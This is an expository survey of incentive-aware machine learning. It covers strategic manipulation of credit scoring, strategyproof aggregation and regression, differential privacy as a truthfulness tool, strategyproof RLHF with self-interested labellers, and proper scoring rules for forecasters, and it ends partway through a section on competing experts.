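# Learning from self-interested agents: incentive compatibility and its effects on robustness

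## Background: what changes when the data have interests

Most machine-learning methods treat data as a passive record and assume that future cases will resemble the cases in the sample. That assumption can fail when the data come from people, firms or programs with a stake in what the algorithm decides. Borrowers who want better credit scores and sellers who want higher search rankings can change the data the algorithm receives. Researchers study this problem under several names, including strategic classification and incentive-aware machine learning. They take most of their tools from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, and from mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to the result the rule-maker wants.

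### A lender whose applicants learn the rule

Digital lenders in Kenya and elsewhere decide on small loans by scoring how applicants use their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) relay a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months testing one lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards. He worked out the scoring rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Ordinary customers adapt too. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed the hope of a bigger digital loan among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile account. Saving for this reason may or may not make them better borrowers.

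To measure the effect, Björkegren and colleagues built a phone app and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations kept them from making real loans, so the app paid users up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings a week if their phone behaviour looked like that of a target group, such as high earners. Some participants learned only the target, while others also saw the formula. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Disclosing the formula made a standard prediction rule perform 23% worse.

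A model that fits past data can fail in use because people change their behaviour to raise their scores. Suppose a score adds β points for each unit of some behaviour, and shifting the behaviour by d units costs a person (c/2)d². The person gains βd, so the best shift is d = β/c. The shift is largest where the rule puts the most weight and faking is easiest. If c were the same for everybody, all scores would rise by the same amount and the lender could subtract it, but c varies between people. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the true outcome rises by 3 for each unit of the main behaviour, and c is one-tenth as large for half the population as for the other half. With a weight of 3, people with the higher c add 3 units and gain 9 points, while people with the lower c add 30 units and gain 90. Without gaming, the outcomes have a standard deviation of only about 3, much less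 than either gain. The fitted model's mean squared error is 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 in use. Better estimation would not have helped, because even the coefficients that generated the data have an error of 4,148 in use.

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with books. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if an admissions office used that number, parents could buy books nobody reads to raise it.

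### Games and equilibria

An agent here is a person, firm or program that acts to raise its own payoff. The designer is whoever chooses the learning algorithm or the rules of the interaction. An agent's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome after subtracting its drawbacks. For the phone users, it is the weekly payment minus the bother of making extra calls. A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest utility, given what everyone else does.

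The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and each cell lists the row agent's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a best response whatever the others do. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Both agents would get 2 instead of 1 if they both cooperated, so an equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for everyone in it. An equilibrium doesn't require dominant strategies. The best side of the road to drive on depends on which side others use, yet everyone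 driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents choose at the same time. In a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds after seeing it. Hardt and colleagues model classification this way. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, and a player called Contestant then changes their features from x to Δ(x) at a cost c(x, Δ(x)). Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) matches the true label of the original x. Contestant's payoff is f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)), where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected will change their features if doing so gets them accepted at a cost below 2. Jury does best by anticipating these responses when choosing f.

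### What a learner minimises

Most supervised learning relies on empirical risk minimisation. Given m past cases with features xᵢ and known answers yᵢ, the designer picks the model f with the smallest average error on them, (1/m) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). This is justified when new cases come from the same distribution, because the average error on a large enough sample will then be close to the error on new cases. Self-interested agents change the distribution by responding to the model. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), the classifier is trained on features from before anyone reacted and tested on features that users have changed in response to it. The error that matters is therefore that of f(Δ(x)), where Δ(x) is the changed features and depends on f.

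Other algorithms learn round by round and are usually judged by their regret, which is how much worse the learner did than the best single fixed choice in hindsight. If one of two options would have yielded a total payoff of 600 over 1,000 rounds, the other 450, and the learner got 570, its regret is 30, or 0.03 per round. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the sequence of payoffs.

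That hindsight comparison holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, but if a lender had used a different rule all along, applicants would have gamed that rule instead. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) therefore uses Stackelberg regret, which compares the learner's losses with those the best fixed classifier would have had if agents had responded to it. The best rule can differ between the two measures, because a rule that does well on the features people actually showed may be one they would have learned to fool.

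### Incentive compatibility and the revelation principle

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. It is incentive-compatible when telling the truth, or showing one's real features, is a best response, and this property has stronger and weaker forms.

Strategyproofness is the strong form of incentive compatibility, under which telling the truth is a best response whatever the others do. An auction is strategyproof if the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For example, an item may be worth 10 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 7, every bid above 7 wins at the same price of 7. If the best rival bid is 12, winning would mean paying 12 for something worth 10. No other bid does better than 10 in either case, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do.

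Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility requires only that telling the truth be best on average for an agent who has correct beliefs about the others and expects them to be truthful too. If some of them lie, the guarantee no longer holds. Approximate incentive compatibility allows a small gain from lying, up to some amount ε. This may be enough in practice if working out a good lie takes more effort than a gain of ε is worth, but that is an assumption about people that no theorem establishes.

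By the revelation principle, a designer can't do better with a mechanism in which everybody lies predictably than with one in which everybody tells the truth. In any equilibrium of any mechanism, an agent with private information θ, called its type, sends some message s(θ). The designer can build a second mechanism in which each agent reports a type and the mechanism sends the corresponding message to the original on the agent's behalf. An agent of type θ who claims to be θ′ then gets what s(θ′) would have brought in the original, where s(θ) was at least as good. Telling the truth is therefore a best response in the new mechanism, and the outcome is the same as before.

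In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, bidding one's full value earns nothing, so bidders bid less than their value. With two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, each bids half their value in equilibrium. If the auctioneer instead asks for values and promises to use half of each as the bid, honest bidders produce the same winner and the same price. The same construction works for any mechanism's equilibrium, so if no truthful mechanism can reach a result in equilibrium, no other mechanism can either, and the designer needs to search only truthful ones.

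The step "the agent could have sent s(θ′)" in the proof assumes that any agent can imitate any other without special difficulty. The principle can fail when some people can fake a feature and others cannot, as Björkegren and colleagues note of settings like theirs.

Strategyproofness is also harder to get than the auction suggests. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that pick one outcome from the agents' rankings without using chance. They proved that if agents may hold any ranking and at least three outcomes can win, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same agent's favourite always wins. Voting for a single favourite, for example, is not strategyproof. In a vote with nine voters, four might rank A over B over C, three B over C over A, and two C over B over A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes. If the two supporters of C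 vote for B instead, B wins with five, which they prefer to A winning.

The theorem does not apply in every setting. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, and so is the second-price auction, where payments give bidders a reason to bid truthfully and preferences are assumed to have a restricted form. In learning from people's preferences, ways of avoiding the theorem can reduce accuracy.

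### Where self-interest gets in

The most familiar way people's interests affect data is through what they report. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to look poorer.

Agents can also change their features without lying, as when an applicant really does make the calls or buy the books. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, contrasts a borrower who opens more credit cards but becomes no more creditworthy with a student who studies harder to reach an admission threshold and becomes a better candidate. The borrower's change is a manipulation, which alters a report or feature but not the fact of interest, while the student's is an improvement, which alters the true outcome as well. An algorithm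 that uses only the features may be unable to distinguish the two, and a designer who suppresses every reaction will also suppress the useful ones.

Algorithms that learn by trial and error depend on people's choices and on the rewards those people deliver. A platform that tests products by recommending them learns nothing about a product that users refuse to try. A seller who knows about the test can ship better goods during it than afterward.

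Finally, the agents may be running learning algorithms themselves. Programmers often treat the other agents as part of a fixed environment, which lets them use methods built for a single learner. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is correct only while the other agents' strategies stay fixed, so it fails when they are learning. For example, when two pricing programs adjust to each other, each program's price changes alter the best price for the other.

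### Robust to what, compared with what

Robustness means how little a system's performance falls when something about the agents changes. The term covers several kinds of change, including manipulation by agents and differences between the agents and the designer's model of them, for instance in what manipulation costs them. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a rule designed to account for manipulation had a squared error of 1.9 when the designer used the correct costs. The error rose to 10.8 when the designer assumed costs twice their true size and ignored how behaviours interact, but this was still far below the 3,961 of an ordinary regression in the same setting.

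Third, more capable agents replace the present ones. In the Kenyan experiment, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to shift their behaviour than people at the 10th, and a man with 30 SIM cards presumably found it easier still. The researchers tried to allow for more capable agents by running focus groups to find the most effective tricks and then discussing them with every participant. A rule tuned to today's applicants has no such protection against tricks they learn later.

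To call a system "more robust" also requires a comparison. The Kenyan data allow two. The errors below, in US dollars, come from the 2020 draft and pool the predictions of income, intelligence and phone activity:

| | Standard rule | Rule that anticipates gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for behaviour | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, formula hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

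Each column compares a rule's performance with its own performance under honest agents. Each row compares the system with and without the protective design, and the result depends on the row. The protected rule is slightly worse when nobody has a reason to game it and clearly better once the formula is public. It also did better while the formula was hidden, when participants could not tell which rule would pay them. Deterrence cannot explain that, and Björkegren and colleagues suspect that the protected rule's smaller coefficients predicted better. Some of its advantage in the last row may have the same source. The 2025 draft estimates that disclosure worsened performance by 9.3% for the protected rule and 23% for the standard one, with standard errors of 4.2 and 5.9 percentage points, so the direction is more certain than the size.

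Self-interested agents differ from worst-case attackers, who do whatever hurts the system most. Early research on adversarial learning used zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues consider these a poor fit for decisions such as admissions, because a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student. Protection against the worst case also covers self-interested agents with the same options, but the designer may give up accuracy to guard against moves that no applicant has a reason to make.

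## Combining reports from people who want to move the result

Suppose five people each report a number and a designer publishes one figure for the group. Their true values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, and each person wants the published figure to be as close as possible to their own value. If the designer publishes the mean, honest reports give 38. The first person can lower it to 10 by reporting −130, because the other four values add up to 180 and (180 − 130) / 5 = 10. If the designer publishes the median instead, honest reports give 30, and the first person can't lower it. Any number they report below 30 leaves two reports below 30 and two above, so the median stays at 30. If they report a number above 30, the median rises, moving further from their true value.

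### Why the median gives no reason to lie

An agent has single-peaked preferences when it likes one outcome best, called its peak, and likes outcomes on either side less the further they lie from it. Someone with a peak at 30 prefers 35 to 40 and 25 to 20, but may rank 25 and 40 either way.

With an odd number of such agents, the median is strategyproof, meaning that no agent can get an outcome it prefers by misreporting its peak, whatever the others report. Let m be the median when an agent reports its true peak y, with the other reports held fixed. If y equals m, the agent already has its favourite outcome. If y is below m, any report up to m leaves the median unchanged, and a report above m either leaves it unchanged or raises it, further from y. The same argument applies in reverse if y is above m.

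Groups can't profit from lying either. If some people coordinate their lies and push the median down from m, more than half of all reports are now below m, while fewer than half were before. At least one of the liars must therefore have a peak at m or higher, and that person has helped move the result away from their own peak. Economists call a rule group-strategyproof if no group can misreport so that one member gains and none loses.

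With an even number of reports, the median is usually taken as the average of the two middle values, which lets people gain by misreporting. Suppose one person's preferred result is 0 and another's is 1. Honest reports give 0.5, but the first person can get 0 by reporting −1. Always using the lower of the two middle values removes this incentive.

Other rules have the same property. In 1980 Hervé Moulin proved that in one dimension, every strategyproof rule that treats the agents alike is a median of their reports and some fixed numbers chosen in advance, called phantoms. Depending on where the designer places the phantoms, the result can be the ordinary median, the smallest report, the largest report, or a constant that doesn't depend on the reports.

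### Resisting bad data and removing the reason to lie

Statisticians also like the median because it tolerates the corruption of almost half the data. If a fault replaced any two of the five numbers above, the median would still lie between the smallest and largest of the other three, whereas a single bad number can move the mean by any amount. The median resists both errors and exaggeration because it depends only on which side of it each report falls, not on how far away the report is.

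However, a rule can be strategyproof without being robust to faulty reports. Publishing the smallest report is strategyproof, since the person with the lowest value gets what they want and everyone else could only move the result further below their own values. But a single faulty report of −1,000 would become the published figure. A dictatorship has the same weakness if the dictator's report is the faulty one.

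When people report several numbers at once, such as a set of thresholds for moderating online content, their reports can be combined by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Each voter in effect pulls the result towards their report with the same force, however far away the report is. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives a classical proof that no colluding minority can move this point wherever it likes. The paper also shows that a single voter can gain from lying, and that no fixed limit on the gain holds in every case.

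Voters can still gain by lying under the geometric median because they choose the direction in which their report pulls the result. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) explains that moving a report straight away from the geometric median doesn't change the result, so plain exaggeration is useless. Moving the report sideways does change it. In an example with three voters by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the result is about 1.15 times as far from one voter's target when that voter is honest as when they tell the best lie. The gain can be much larger when the other voters disagree mostly along one line. A strategic voter then shifts their report towards that line, and if everyone does so, the vote becomes almost entirely about the most polarised issue.

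El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that a voter can gain a lot by misreporting only if their target is in a very particular place. They prove a limit on this gain when there are many voters whose reports are drawn independently from a smooth distribution, and the limit depends on that distribution. A designer who wants an exact guarantee can take the median of each coordinate separately, which is strategyproof for voters who judge a result by its distance from their target.

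### Fitting a line to reported data

In regression, the designer uses features of each agent to predict a separate number for each one. The fashion chain Zara, for instance, forecast demand at each shop partly from its manager's requests, and managers often inflated their requests when popular items were scarce. In the usual model, the features are public, and each agent reports one private number and wants its own prediction to be close to that number's true value.

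Ordinary least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. A report's influence grows with its distance from the line, so agents can gain influence by exaggerating. Ofer Dekel, Felix Fischer and Ariel Procaccia proved that minimising the sum of absolute errors is group-strategyproof if the designer breaks ties suitably. When everyone has the same features, this method predicts the median of the reports.

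The argument for a single agent resembles the one for the median. Suppose the honest fit predicts less than the agent's true value. If the agent reports a different number that is still above the prediction, its absolute error changes by the same constant for every nearby line, so the old line still has the lowest total error among them. Because total error is convex (it has no separate valleys), the old line is also still the best overall. If the agent reports a number below the prediction, the fit can only move down, further from the truth.

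Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, showed that the guarantee still holds if the designer gives agents different weights or adds a convex penalty for complicated models, as long as neither depends on the reports. They also generalised the "resistant line" of classical statistics, which is built from medians of groups of points, to any number of features. They found that every deterministic strategyproof rule has, in some cases, at least twice the squared error of least squares on the true data. The gap is much smaller in the example of the five numbers, where the squared errors add up to 3,880 around the mean and 4,200 around the median, about 8% more.

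For years, the best general guarantee for n agents was an error at most n times the optimum, which is almost no guarantee for a large dataset. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this factor to d + 1, where d is the number of coefficients in the model. Its rule minimises Σ √τᵢ |yᵢ − prediction|, where τᵢ is agent i's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the model can move towards that one observation. The leverages add up to d and depend only on the public features, so the rule is still strategyproof.

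The proof splits the squared error into two parts. No model with these features can reduce the first part, which is the same for all of them and at most the optimum, OPT. The square root of the second part is at most the weighted sum of absolute errors. The new rule minimizes that sum, so the sum is no larger than it is for the least-squares line, where the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by √d × √OPT. Squaring this bound gives d × OPT, and adding the first part gives a total of at most (d + 1) × OPT.

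No strategyproof rule has a better worst case, even if the designer picks one at random from a list of such rules. A randomised rule can do better if honesty only has to be best on average over the rule's random draws and agents care about the absolute size of their error. In that setting, Huang and colleagues fit a random set of agents exactly, about half as many as there are coefficients, and use the remaining freedom to fit everyone else. With ten coefficients, this lowers the worst-case ratio from 11 to about 1.83. If agents care about the square of their error, the ratio returns to 11. The benefit of randomising therefore depends on how agents weigh their errors, which a designer will seldom know.

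There is some evidence that people respond to these differences. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study by Javier Perote and co-authors that found more misreporting under least squares than under a strategyproof resistant line.

### Keeping the manipulable rule

A designer might also keep least squares and accept that people will lie. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) proves that when reports have to stay within a fixed range, a Nash equilibrium always exists and all equilibria produce the same fitted line.

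Suppose the five people above may report anything from 0 to 100 and the designer publishes the mean. In equilibrium, the people at 10, 20 and 30 report 0 and the people at 40 and 90 report 100, so the mean is 40. All five have lied, yet the squared errors between their true positions and 40 add up to 3,900, barely more than the 3,880 around the true mean and less than the 4,200 around the true median.

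The designer could get the same 40 from honest reports by asking people for their true values and taking the median of those values and the phantoms 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Hossain and Shah show that every regression method in their class has a strategyproof counterpart like this. The revelation principle alone guarantees only that honesty is a best response when the others are honest too.

The error can be much larger in the worst case. The price of anarchy is the total error at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total error the designer could have reached with honest data. For the mean, this ratio can be as large as the number of people. If nine people have a true value of 1 and the tenth has 0.9, the honest mean is 0.99. The tenth person can lower it to 0.9 by reporting 0, which makes the total squared error ten times as large. In regression, the ratio can grow without bound.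 Hossain and Shah show this with an example of four people, two of whom sit close together near the middle of the line and pull in opposite directions. The ratio increases as those two get closer.

These ratios become very large because the honest fit in the examples is nearly perfect, so even a small error is many times larger. Moving a figure from 0.99 to 0.9 may still not matter much to anyone. A more practical worry is that agents have to find the equilibrium first. Under least squares, agents who take turns improving their reports in some cases never reach it in a finite number of steps, although in Hossain and Shah's experience they usually get there quickly.

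### Limiting what one report can do

Another way to discourage lying is to limit how much any single report can affect the outcome. Differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data, does this by randomising the outcome. A randomised rule is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is only slightly above 1 when ε is small.

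Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar pointed out in 2007 that a differentially private rule leaves agents little to gain from lying. *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the inequalities. Let an agent's utility run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and let T and L be its expected utility when it tells the truth and when it lies. Lying makes each outcome at most e^ε times as likely, so L ≤ e^ε T, and therefore L − T ≤ (1 − e^−ε)L ≤ ε. With ε = 0.01, an agent can gain at most a hundredth of the difference between its best and worst outcomes by lying. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the preferences, so it applies to many problems for which no exactly strategyproof rule exists.

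It also covers groups, but the protection weakens as they grow. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) gives a looser bound of 2ε for one agent and 2kε for a coalition of k.

The added noise makes the result less accurate, so the method suits large groups. If 1,000 people report numbers between 0 and 100, one report can shift the mean by at most 0.1, and random noise with a typical size of 1 gives ε = 0.1. With five people, one report can shift the mean by as much as 20, and the same guarantee requires noise with a typical size of 200.

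Kobbi Nissim, Rann Smorodinsky and Moshe Tennenholtz raised the more basic objection that if no report changes the outcome much, every report is nearly optimal, including every lie. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) recounts their finding that misreporting can even be a dominant strategy in such a mechanism. People may misreport for a slight benefit, or to avoid the effort of working out an honest answer. The median doesn't have quite this problem, because a person whose report could decide the outcome still has a real reason to get it right. Later researchers built mechanisms that are both private and exactly truthful, though these can stop being truthful when people also dislike revealing information.

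*Incentive-Aware Learning for Large Markets* (2018) assumes that lying has a cost, which gives agents a motive to report honestly. Its main application is learning a reserve price, the lowest price at which a seller will let an item go. Bidders who expect the seller to learn from their bids have a reason to bid low now to reduce the reserve later. The paper proves that a learner can still come close to the best result if each agent is a small part of the market and manipulation costs something. Together, these conditions limit manipulation because a bidder with little influence won't pay much to use it. In auctions, the seller can create the cost by slightly changing the rules. The proof doesn't cover bidders with a large share of the market.

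### Language models trained on people's preferences

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labellers compare pairs of answers, an algorithm fits a reward function that predicts which answers they prefer, and developers train the model to produce answers with high reward. When labellers disagree about how a model should behave, each has a reason to shape the result.

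*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with k labellers who each judge n pairs of answers. Each answer has d features, and a labeller's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that differ between labellers. The designer wants the model, or policy, with the highest average reward.

The simplest example has two labellers and two possible answers. Answer A scores ½ on both features, while answer B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. The total reward is 1 for A and ¾ for B, so if both label honestly, the algorithm picks A and labeller 1 gets ½. If labeller 1 instead labels as though they disliked the second feature, with weights of 1 and −1, the estimated totals become ½ for A and ¾ for B. The algorithm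 then picks B, so labeller 1 gets ¾ and labeller 2 gets nothing.

In another example, one strategic labeller does far more damage. Every other labeller likes answer A. This one benefits slightly from B, which also scores high on a feature that nobody cares about. By pretending to care intensely about that feature, the labeller makes the algorithm choose B, and the group's welfare falls from near its maximum to almost zero. The proof concerns a method that fits a separate reward function to each labeller and then maximises the total. It also makes the generous assumption that the liar can claim a preference as strong as those of all the others combined. Limiting each labeller's total weight would weaken this attack, but wouldn't stop the smaller one in the first example.

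Making the method strategyproof can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof treats answers as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a strategyproof method that can choose among three or more answers must always pick the favourite of one particular labeller, the dictator. Suppose the dictator values their favourite answer at 1 and another answer at almost 1, while every other labeller values the dictator's favourite at about 0 and the second answer at about 1. The dictator's choice gives a total of about 1, while the second answer would have given almost k. A further theorem by Gibbard extends the result to methods that use chance. More data doesn't help, because the problem remains even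 if the designer knows every report perfectly.

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and accept approximate honesty. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. For each labeller separately, find the weights that make their labels most probable.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the labeller acted on. It shrinks as the labeller judges more pairs.
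3. Pick one point from each labeller's region and take the median of each weight across labellers. Repeat for every possible combination of points, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score every policy by its reward under the least favourable median in this set.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The added assumption is that the designer can adjust the average amount of each feature independently of the others, so that the available policies fill a box. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Labellers therefore care only about the sign of each median, and they can't improve it by lying, by the same argument as for the five numbers. The two-answer example breaks this assumption because the only way to get more of the first feature is to give up some of the second, which is why lying about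 the second helped the labeller. Real answers often involve such trade-offs. For instance, a more cautious answer may be less helpful.

If the designer could see the labellers' weights directly, the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof. Estimation errors leave some room for lying, and with probability at least 1 − δ the gain is at most

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κᵢ measures how poorly labeller i's comparisons cover the policies that the algorithm might choose. To halve the bound, each labeller has to judge about four times as many pairs. The loss in welfare is at most

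constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × κ*,

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. More labellers shrink the first term but increase the second, so if k doubles, n has to roughly quadruple to keep the second term from growing.

The first term depends on the median of the labellers' weights approaching their average. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this for labellers drawn at random from a distribution without extreme values, but the derivation also requires the distribution's median and mean to coincide. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so the group as a whole would benefit from more of the feature. The median is −0.1, so the algorithm removes the feature, and recruiting more labellers in the same proportions won't change that.

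### Counting votes instead of intensities

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels without tracking who gave them, has the same weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays an argument by Anand Siththaranjan and co-authors that pooling acts like a Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it. Suppose three labellers rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. First place is worth two points and second place one, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If two of the first group falsely rank B last, A wins by 6 points to 5.

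*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion under different assumptions. It treats deployment as a long series of choices between two answers and assumes that utilities add up across them. If the designer settles each choice by a vote that counts only which answer each person prefers, nobody gains by lying, just as in a majority vote between two options. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each choice is one such rule.

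Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF has the same effect on everyone's welfare as answering each query the way a randomly chosen labeller would. If labellers always pick the answer they prefer, the method is therefore strategyproof. If their choices are noisy, labellers can gain influence by exaggerating. For example, a labeller who slightly prefers A and would honestly pick it 60% of the time can pick it every time instead.

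The two results are compatible because they assume the trained model uses its scores differently. In the Borda example, only the top-scoring option is chosen, so a labeller can gain by lowering a rival option's score enough that it loses. The theorem by Wojtowicz and colleagues applies to a model that gives each answer with some probability, so a labeller's vote changes how often an answer appears. It doesn't cover a system that always gives the highest-scoring answer.

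Honest votes don't guarantee a good outcome. If 99 people slightly prefer A and one person would suffer badly from it, a vote chooses A. Letting a randomly chosen person decide can therefore produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the last from 2,387 people. The pattern was mostly absent, and the strategyproof rule lost only a limited share of the best welfare in all four. On the language-model data, however, the strategyproof rule, pooled RLHF and even the welfare-maximising model all left some people worse off than a model that answers at random.

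### Money, reputation and the choice of whom to ask

Payments can avoid the trade-off between honesty and welfare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss their report causes to others. In the example with two labellers, labeller 1's lie raised their own reward from ½ to ¾ and cut labeller 2's from ½ to 0. Under VCG, labeller 1 would have to pay ½ for lying, which would leave them with ¼. If they reported honestly, they would pay nothing and keep ½. Labeller 1 therefore does better by being honest, and the designer gets the best policy.

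This requires that people value outcomes in money and that the platform can charge them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. The platform could also pay labellers for accuracy, using the methods for rewarding forecasters. When it can't check their answers, it could pay them based on how those answers relate to other people's. These methods are harder to apply to ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that a company collecting feedback from anonymous users can't rely on contracts, tests or questions with known answers.

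A platform can reward honest reports with influence instead of money if it later learns the truth. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation app whose users judge statements about traffic and want the platform to give their views more weight. Road sensors later reveal who was right, and the platform adjusts each person's weight accordingly. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then best for the users, and that the platform's regret over T rounds grows only like √T. The median's regret grows in proportion to T, because the median never gives more weight to the most accurate person, even if one driver is always right and the rest are guessing. But the method needs facts that someone can check, so it can't settle disagreements about taste or values.

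All these rules deal with people who answer dishonestly. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that whoever assigns the questions can steer a model even when every answer is honest. Suppose Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe. An organiser who knows this can give Alice the health question and Bob the political one to get two "unsafe" labels, or swap them to get two "safe" ones. Either way, each person answers one question and each question gets one answer, so a check on participation would find nothing wrong.

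To test this, Liu and colleagues took 104 people's existing safety ratings of chatbot answers and simulated a project in which each person could judge only three answers. An algorithm used people's past ratings to choose who judged what, while keeping everyone's workload and the gender balance of each panel fixed. In one split of the data, the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from about 16% to 72%. In another it rose only from 0% to 5%, so the effect depends heavily on the material. In a second task, which used ratings of road hazards in videos, they could push the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100. The gap between the raised and lowered scores narrowed when they used a rule that ignored past ratings to fix some assignments in advance, while each person still rated the same number of videos.

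## Rewarding forecasters for the truth

A designer can pay forecasters for accuracy once the outcome of an event is known, but some natural measures of accuracy reward them for overstating their confidence.

### Scores that make honesty pay

A scoring rule compares a stated probability p with the outcome r, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, or quadratic loss, which charges (p − r)². A forecaster who believes the probability is b expects to lose

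b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = b. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects to lose 0.21. Reporting 0.9 instead raises the expected loss to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30.

The absolute loss |p − r|, another natural choice, is not proper. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 has expected loss 0.7 − 0.4p, so reporting 1 minimizes the loss. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives an example in which one expert believes an event has probability 0.49 and another is certain it will happen. Under absolute loss the first expert reports 0, so the algorithm receives two opposite forecasts that tie, although the experts' beliefs together clearly favour the event. When the paper appeared, the election site FiveThirtyEight rated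 pollsters mainly by absolute loss.

A proper score also fails if forecasters care about something other than their expected score. Television weather forecasters may announce a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because viewers dislike getting wet unexpectedly. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) warns that winner-take-all contests also distort incentives. Suppose two people both believe an event has probability 0.7, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report honestly, they tie. If one reports 0.71 instead, that person wins if the event happens, which both believe is 70% likely.

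### Experts who compete for influence

A learner with many forecasters usually gives more influence to those who have done well. Under the standard multiplicative update, each forecaster starts with a weight of 1, and after every event the algorithm multiplies that weight by 1 − η × loss, where the step size η sets how fast the weights change. The learner then follows each forecaster with probability equal to their share of the total weight. This is a no-regret method if the forecasters report honestly, but those who want influence may not.

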